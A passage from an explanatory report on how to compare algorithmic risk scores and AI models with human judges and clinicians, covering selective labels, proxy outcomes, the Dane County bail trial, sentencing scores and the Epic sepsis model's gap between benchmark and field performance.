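| As risky as released defendants with equal scores | 18 | 13% |
| Up to 20 points riskier than those defendants | 18 to 42 | 13% to 17% |

The algorithm wins under both the second and third assumptions, and would stop winning only if the jailed defendants were at least 35 points riskier than released defendants with equal scores. Rambachan and colleagues call such a figure a "breakdown" level, and they calculated one for personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences between applicants, a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear. Readers who know the bank, or the court, can judge whether differences of that size are likely. A breakdown level is therefore more informative than a single figure, which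 is all the two bail studies reported, although Rambachan and colleagues note that the data allowed a range.

Some comparisons need no assumption about the hidden outcomes. Suppose judges released 90 of 100 defendants with similar records, and 9 of those released failed to appear. Even if all 10 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, only 19 of the 100 would have failed. A rule that jails all 100 is therefore wrong in at least 81 cases, and a rule that releases all 100 is wrong in at most 19.

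Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a much more general result for comparing algorithms with one another. They count an algorithm's errors separately for two groups, such as two races, and measure fairness by how close the groups are in the share of people who get each decision. This fairness measure does not depend on outcomes, so selective labels do not affect it. For some algorithms, they can construct a replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes were. For other measures of error and fairness, they again have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are alike.

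Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial in which judges see a risk score in only some cases can also narrow the range of estimates for how well the score would do alone.

### Aims that the score leaves out

All of these methods compare judges and algorithms on a chosen outcome, such as failure to appear, but a judge may also care about other things. Economists call the resulting error omitted payoff bias, because the comparison leaves out part of what the judge was trying to achieve.

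Suppose the judges in the first example jailed many of the 120 defendants for threatening a witness or a former partner. These defendants might be quite likely to come to court. If only 18 of them would have failed to appear, the algorithm has a lower failure rate than the judges, but releasing them could still be a serious mistake. A judge may also release a single parent with a high risk score because jail would send the children into care. The comparison counts that release as an error if the parent misses a hearing.

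Kleinberg and colleagues recognised the problem and checked two other aims that judges might have had, preventing violent crime and reducing racial inequality. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. This makes it less likely that judges were accepting more crime overall to achieve one of those aims. The checks do not cover aims that the court's data can't measure, such as protecting a witness who is too frightened to report a threat.

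Rambachan shows that if a judge might care about every characteristic of a defendant, no data could show that the judge had predicted badly, because any pattern of decisions could reflect the judge's values. The same is true if the hidden outcomes could take any value. To identify mistakes, a researcher has to rule out some of the judge's possible aims and limit the values the missing outcomes could take.

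Rambachan therefore allowed judges to care directly about some characteristics, such as race, and assumed that others, such as a history of missed hearings, mattered only as evidence of risk. Because cases were assigned to judges by chance, he could set a limit on how often jailed defendants would have failed to appear. He then looked for judges who had released riskier defendants while jailing less risky ones. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, a judge releases a group that fails to appear 40% of the time and jails another group that would fail to appear at most 30% of the time. Neither the preferences the test allows nor private information can explain that choice.

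At least 20% of the New York City judges in the study, which covered 2008 to 2013, made systematic mistakes of this sort. They responded too little to differences in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Rambachan then simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm and measured the result by a weighted average of the failure rate and the share of defendants jailed. He assumed the least favourable hidden outcomes his limits allowed.

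Replacing these judges with the algorithm only for the very high-risk and very low-risk defendants on whom they made mistakes never made the result worse, and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in all their cases had mixed effects, and with some weights made the result up to 25% worse. The published version, Rambachan (2024), keeps the estimate of at least 20% and the finding in favour of partial replacement. That finding is more useful than a single verdict on judges and machines because it identifies the cases in which a court has good evidence for preferring the algorithm.

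### When the record measures something else

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if it records the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Health systems used an algorithm to find patients with complex conditions who would benefit from extra help coordinating their care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

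In the United States, care for Black patients often costs considerably less than care for white patients with similar needs. An algorithm that predicts costs can therefore place healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $12,000 of care a year and the other $8,000. An algorithm that predicted both figures perfectly would rank the first patient higher. A nurse who rated the two as equally ill would be right, but would score worse than the algorithm in any test that used spending as the reference standard, no matter how many patients the test included.

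More data about each patient may not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have, since useless data will do no harm. But a patient's type of insurance might predict spending well and illness badly. Including it would then raise the algorithm's measured accuracy but make it worse at ranking patients by how sick they are.

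De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a similar problem in child protection. Staff on a telephone hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. Existing algorithms help by predicting whether the authorities will eventually remove the child from the home. The staff consider more broadly whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk need help other than removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that staff treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict removal did not. If the staff were scored on removals, they would appear to have raised false alarms. In some of these cases, the social worker's visit may have made the child safer, so that a correct warning looks unnecessary. The staff may also share a bias, and researchers can't tell from removal records which explanation is right.

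Bail studies that use rearrest have the same weakness, because a defendant who commits a crime and isn't caught counts as a success. But a proxy can be useful when it is available for everyone. A lender can check whether applicants it refused later defaulted on loans from other lenders, and a hospital can check what happened to patients it did not test.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, used this kind of follow-up to study algorithms that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm a blocked artery by cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. They do this only for patients they already suspect of having a blockage, so the rest have no confirmed diagnosis.

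The researchers trained three existing ECG models on patients who had undergone catheterisation at one American hospital, to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers then ran the models on patients from 65,854 emergency visits who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. When the models ranked these patients by their risk of a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days, their AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than chance.

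The models lost so much accuracy that they tended to rank the patients in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, and a patient with a normal ECG usually gets catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe pain or a blood test result. In an invented example, 5% of patients with normal ECGs and 5% of those with abnormal ECGs have disease that the ECG can't show, and a further 20% of those with abnormal ECGs have disease that it can.

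| | All patients | Share ill among all | Share ill among tested | Share ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 1,000 | 5% (50) | 50% (45 of 90) | 0.5% (5 of 910) |
| Abnormal ECG | 1,000 | 25% (250) | 26% (230 of 900) | 20% (20 of 100) |

An algorithm trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is a more dangerous sign than an abnormal one. That is true of those patients, so the algorithm would score well on other tested patients, but it would be badly wrong about untested ones.

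Part of the drop in the real study could come from the change of outcome, since a stent within ten days is not the same as a cardiac event within 30 days. A second experiment avoids this problem. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, who had all had an invasive examination of their arteries, then used each model to predict the same cardiac events in the same untested American patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients this model ranked safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it ranked most at risk.

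The researchers also tried to correct the problem in a simulation by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. This failed when they judged resemblance by the algorithm's input alone, but worked when they also used the information that had led doctors to order the test. Similarly, a bail study can treat cases that match in its data as alike only if the data include what the judge knew.

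Following up untested patients is an imperfect check, because some missed heart disease causes no event within 30 days and some events have other causes. But it still revealed flaws in models that looked good on every patient with a confirmed diagnosis. Bail researchers have no equivalent check for failure to appear, because a defendant jailed until trial cannot skip a hearing.

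## Do risk scores decide better than judges in bail and sentencing?

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggested that by using risk scores, New York City could jail far fewer defendants without increasing crime. Courts that have used risk scores in real cases have seen smaller effects. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where seeing a score barely changed judges' accuracy. Decisions based on the score alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did.

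### The Dane County trial

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges who decide whether to release people shortly after arrest. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of violent crime is high. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn these ratings into a recommendation. Dane County's formula recommended either a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or cash bail (money a person must deposit to be released). Some people pay the bail and go home, so cash bail doesn't always lead to jail.

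In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not influence in which cases the judge saw the scores. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The human baseline was therefore working judges with their usual information, unlike in the online experiments with COMPAS.

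Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Judges disagreed with the recommendation 30% of the time when they had not seen it and a little under 25% of the time when they had. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not make the judges noticeably more accurate. The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show why.

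| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

The first row shows the judges' misses. Their false alarms are the people who had to post cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Selective labels make it impossible to count these people directly, but the difference in false alarms between the two columns can still be calculated. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges with the score gave signature bonds to 7 more of these people per 1,000, so they must have imposed unnecessary bail on about 7 fewer.

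Judges given the score made about 11 fewer misses and 7 fewer false alarms per 1,000 cases. Chance could easily produce differences this small in groups of about 945, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. The margin of error on misses is roughly 4 percentage points either way, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected in the interim data.

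### The score on its own

Judges made every decision in the trial, so researchers have to infer how the risk-score formula would have performed on its own from cases in which the judge disagreed with it. In the group without printouts, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond.

Court records show whether the 195 defendants were arrested again. Suppose that a third of them, 65 people, were. Following the score would then have meant 65 fewer misses and 130 more false alarms. How the other 89 would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. If none of them would have committed a crime, following the score would have spared all 89 unnecessary bail, for an overall result of 41 more false alarms and 65 fewer misses than the judges had. If all 89 would have, the overall result would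 have been 130 more false alarms and 24 more misses. In both cases following the score produces more false alarms, but it could produce either more or fewer misses.

The real estimates have the same pattern. The score alone produced substantially more false alarms than the judges, and the difference in misses was generally not significant. Which did better overall therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the invented example, the best case for the score is 65 fewer misses and 41 more false alarms, so the judges certainly did better only if one false alarm is worse than about 1.6 misses. Ben-Michael and colleagues put the real figure at 1.78. Below that weight, it is unclear from the data which did better, and the score was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

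At least for new crime, the finding that judges outperform the score depends on treating unnecessary cash bail as nearly twice as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, a view many people would not share. If the two are weighted equally, there is no clear answer for arrestees as a whole, although the score still made significantly more errors than judges did for non-white arrestees. For missed court dates and violent crime, the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that the score also made significantly more errors overall.

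### A harsh threshold

Much of the score's poor performance may come from its threshold for recommending cash bail. In the group without printouts, Dane County's formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while judges imposed it on 25%. About 6% of arrestees were arrested for a new violent crime. If 6% would also commit one when released on a signature bond, a rule that assigns cash bail to 36% must be wrong about violence in at least 30% of all cases, while one that assigns it to 25% could be wrong in as few as 19%. The harsher rule therefore has a higher minimum error rate, however well it ranks people by risk.

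A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, shows how much the threshold can vary. *Triage Score* analyses 9,855 cases from that trial. The PSA's ratings work the same way everywhere, but Utah's formula recommended releasing 66% of people without cash bail. Judges who had not seen the recommendation released only 18% without cash bail, and those who had seen it released 24%. The recommendations were therefore far more lenient than the judges in Utah, whereas in Dane County they were harsher. Whether Utah's judges decided better with the score again depends on the weights, and the judgment favours the score more as the harm attributed to cash bail increases.

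A county could therefore change its formula and keep the score. That would help only if the score ranked people well, and in Dane County it probably did not. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results of the trial there. Judges responded to the score. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of people in the group with scores had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

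Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail seemed to have little effect, since they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If that is right, even bail decisions based on perfect forecasts could have prevented few crimes.

### Judges who override the score

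To compare how well judges and a risk score rank defendants, researchers have to compare them at the same release rate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had long received a locally built score and often overrode it. They compared the score with each judge at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or committed a new crime if the court had released the 70% with the lowest scores.

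Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who beat the score seem to recognise real exceptions, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while most of their colleagues see exceptions too often.

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges had similar backgrounds and experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

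These effects are large, but they depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers extrapolated this estimate from the records of more lenient judges, relying on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. When they instead assumed the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other methods of extrapolation gave results close to the original ones, which makes the finding more credible.

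The study is compatible with the Dane County trial. It tested a different score, fitted to local defendants, and set it to match each judge's release rate, whereas the score's recommendations in Dane County used a harsher threshold. Together, the two studies suggest that a good local score can rank defendants better than most judges do, but that a court can lose this advantage by choosing a bad threshold.

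### What happened when courts adopted scores

Kentucky began requiring risk assessment in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crime also increased.

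A recommendation can affect judges' decisions separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, an economist, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the predictions had not changed. Albright attributes the increase to the protection a recommendation gives judges from blame if a release goes wrong.

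*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame may explain this too. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so following a score more closely does not show that judges are deciding better.

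Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, from Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA's development, describes a study of more than 60,000 cases. The study found that more people were released without paying, with no rise in missed court dates or new crime. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies, so the score may not have caused these results. Still, they show that a court can release more people without obvious harm.

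*Man and machine* describes a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies of risk assessment tools. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with the tools, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. The Dane County trial, which had a much stronger design, found neither benefit.

### Consistency and unequal errors

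Scores have a clear advantage in consistency. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Rulings in matched pairs of similar cases agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Some matched cases must have differed in ways the data did not record, but that can't easily explain such a large drop, so a defendant's chances probably depended a good deal on which magistrate was on duty.

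A risk score would stop decisions from depending on which magistrate hears the case, but it would also ignore some of the reasons magistrates make exceptions. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain. Each involved an error in the data, charges from another county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that wasn't in the database.

A score can be consistent and still inaccurate. A review covered in *Man and machine* found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail tools, so even the best of them would rank a defendant who would reoffend below one who would not about a quarter of the time. These errors can also fall unequally across groups. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in one group would have a new arrest, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group would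 have a new arrest. The score then wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people in the first group who would not be rearrested (27%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). When the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect score can make flags equally reliable in both groups and also give both the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

The base rates may be misleading. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a score trained on arrests will rate them as riskier. Missed court dates are a better outcome to predict because they depend less on policing.

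None of this shows that judges are fairer. They see the same arrest records, and a defendant's race can also influence them directly. In the mid-Atlantic study, only a tenth of the judges beat the score, and they did so on both accuracy and fairness. A court choosing between judges and a score should compare the errors of both for each racial group, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. Their comparison favoured the judges for non-white arrestees and was inconclusive for white arrestees.

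### Sentencing has no correct answer to predict

Bail suits this kind of test because it has a narrow purpose. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a crime. A sentence also reflects what an offender deserves for a past crime, and no later event can show whether a judge got that right.

An influential theory by the legal scholar Norval Morris combines the two aims. As *Assessing Risk* explains, what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on the punishment, and a judge may consider the risk of reoffending only within that limit. Suppose a burglary deserves at most three years. A risk score might help a judge choose between one year and three, but it can't show that three was the right limit, or justify five years for someone very likely to reoffend.

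Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and adopted risk scores for non-violent offenders to free prison space for violent ones. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the working paper, they report that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

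Age was one source of the conflict. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counted youth against them. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young offenders less to blame. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, a judge may give the younger one less time even knowing that he is more likely to reoffend. A test based on reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake, which is another example of omitted payoff bias. But not every departure was so principled, as departures also tended to lengthen the sentences of Black offenders, according to *Man and machine*.

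Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations based on risk scores. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. This estimate assumes that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same scores. Even if it is exactly right, a legislature would still have to decide whether less imprisonment is worth slightly more reoffending.

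Virginia also used a risk score for sex offenders, but only to raise sentences, by extending the upper end of the guidelines by up to 300%. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, while those for rape fell. A score can reduce prison use in one programme and increase it in another, depending on how the state uses it.

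### Language models compared with judges

Researchers have begun to compare language models with judges, but the lack of a reference standard limits what these experiments can show. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges.

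The model applied precedent more faithfully than the judges did. Some legal scholars think that judges should soften a rule when it would produce an unjust result, and by that standard the judges did better. The experiment measured adherence to law, which is useful to know about any system that might draft rulings, but it could not show which decisions were more just.

Consistency is an even weaker test for a language model. A developer can set a model to give the same output whenever the input is the same, which would make it 100% consistent even if it sentenced every burglar to ten years. The 76% that Harris County's magistrates achieved is useful for criticising the magistrates, but a higher score would be little evidence that a machine decides well.

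Bail allows a more direct comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the facts that go into the PSA for each Dane County case and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judges in every group of arrestees they examined, and generally did not differ significantly from them in misses. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it did not see the police officer's account or hear the lawyers. Nobody had adjusted its threshold to the county's priorities either, so its harshness may be as weak a guide to how well it ranks people by risk as the PSA's is.

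Researchers can still test parts of sentencing separately. They can check whether a model stays within the legal limits, treats two defendants alike when only their race differs, and predicts reoffending better than a judge. A model could pass all of these tests and still give a first-time thief far too long in prison, because within the legal limits someone has to decide how much punishment a theft deserves.

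## Why does a measured advantage shrink or vanish in use?

Risk scores made less difference in real courts than simulations had suggested, and hospitals have had similar disappointments with medical software. A benchmark-to-field gap is the amount by which a machine does better on test cases than in actual use. Researchers often discover one through external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use.

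### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, updates the score several times an hour, and alerts staff when it is high. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the alert.

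*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

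The change of hospital and a different definition of sepsis both contributed to the lower AUC. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

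### A cue that comes too late

The model also used doctors' own actions, such as prescribing antibiotics, to make its predictions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that prescription adds little. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

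| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors also showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so flagging patients at random would have matched the 5% in the last row. The model looked good only when researchers counted scores that came too late to be useful.

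Other misleading cues exist only where a model was trained. Suppose a hospital keeps its portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to move. A model trained on that hospital's images may learn to recognise images from the portable machine instead of signs of disease. It would then do well on new images from the same hospital but badly at one that uses portable machines for everyone.

Epic began developing a second model in February 2021, months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It released the new version in 2022 and let hospitals retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new model's AUC was between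 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. Even before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. Early records therefore contain useful warnings, so the old model's failure was not simply due to a lack of data.

### Different patients and different records

The new model still worked much better at some health systems than at others, although each had retrained it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

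Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop during a hospital stay. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases and 39% of Michigan's. Laboratory routines also mattered, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model's 60% sensitivity at Michigan applies only to the remaining 70% of cases, so it gave warning of about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

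Changes in equipment can also make a system perform worse. A new image format contributed to the hydronephrosis model's failure in its silent trial, and a change in viewing angle contributed to the failure of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition system.

### Hard, tidy and familiar test cases

Unusually hard test cases can exaggerate a machine's advantage, as the journal cases did for MAI-DxO. Other test cases are too tidy, because the person writing them usually knows the diagnosis already and leaves out most of the irrelevant facts. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. Each language model started with what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, ordered tests, and decided when it had enough evidence for a diagnosis. The best model was right in only about half of the cases, and every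 model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses. Doctors would probably also find these records harder than written cases, so the low scores do not show that doctors would do better.

Developers can even build a test around their system. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assesses patients by working through the guidelines telephone nurses use. It was 95% accurate on 566 invented scenarios. But the developers had designed those scenarios to test specific questions in the guidelines, so every patient had a problem the guidelines covered. A real caller who feels tired and has a sore knee may not fit any guideline.

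The format of the questions can also inflate a model's score. In *CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from tissue images, models chose from ten possible answers. It reports that commercial models chose correctly in 57% to 78% of cases, but in only 32% to 62% when they had to be right under all of ten different orderings of the options. Some drop was inevitable, since ten correct answers are harder to give than one, but a pathologist who knows the diagnosis would not change it because the options had moved. Without options, the same models named the exact disease in 30% to 61% of cases.

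Finally, a model's training data may have included the test answers. Suppose that 100 of 300 test cases were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 65% of the others. Its score is 75%, but a hospital should expect 65% on new patients. AI systems did no worse on the recent cases that MAI-DxO's developers had held back, so memorised answers probably do not explain MAI-DxO's lead unless those cases were much easier.

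### Chatbots in the hands of the public

A model that reasons well from a complete description may fail when the description comes from someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine themselves in the scenarios, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an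 internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the best response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of the chatbot users named one, about 46% of the control group did.

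The models' advantage disappeared in their conversations with users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Some users left out important symptoms, and the opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users then did not include about half of the correct suggestions in their final answers. A model typically offered two or more conditions, most of them wrong, and users were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

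Tests without human users did not predict these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

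The participants were acting, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened. The result also does not apply to every medical program for the public. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain after using a purpose-built symptom checker and sought more appropriate care.

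### Alerts that change the record

Once a machine is in use, it can affect the data researchers later use to score it. One common definition of sepsis counts a patient as possibly infected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, which then looks correct.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would have met the definition of sepsis without the alerts. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 15 more, whose organs are failing for some other reason, so they now meet the definition too. The positive predictive value rises from 20% to 35%, although the model's predictions are no better. If early treatment instead prevents organ damage in 10 of the original 20, the positive predictive value drops to 10%, even though the alerts helped those patients.

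Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new Epic model replaced the old one. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that alerts affect how often sepsis is recorded, because the old model also sent alerts and might have influenced the earlier records in the same way.

### Gaps that are not real

A machine can score lower in the field without becoming less accurate. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each of several preset answers. The best models chose the right level of urgency in 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases. On 10,000 real cases, where the measure was agreement with an existing triage algorithm, they scored 56.1%.

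The second figure measures the models' agreement with another program, which makes mistakes of its own, so the drop of 16 percentage points with real patients may not mean that the models became less accurate. Suppose that program is right for 75% of real patients and a model is right for 72%, the same as on the synthetic cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 54% of cases and both are wrong in 7%. If they choose the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, they agree in about 56% of cases overall. A model that had lost no accuracy could therefore produce the result that Bontrup reports.

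A model's measured performance can change with the reference standard, even when the patients are the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

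A model can also look more accurate when results are counted by patient rather than by alert. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whom the second model flagged had sepsis. But the model rescores patients every 15 minutes, and only about one in 69 of its high scores came in the four hours before sepsis. A developer could accurately report 13%, while a nurse who received every alert would see a rate closer to one in 69.

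### Finding the cause before adoption

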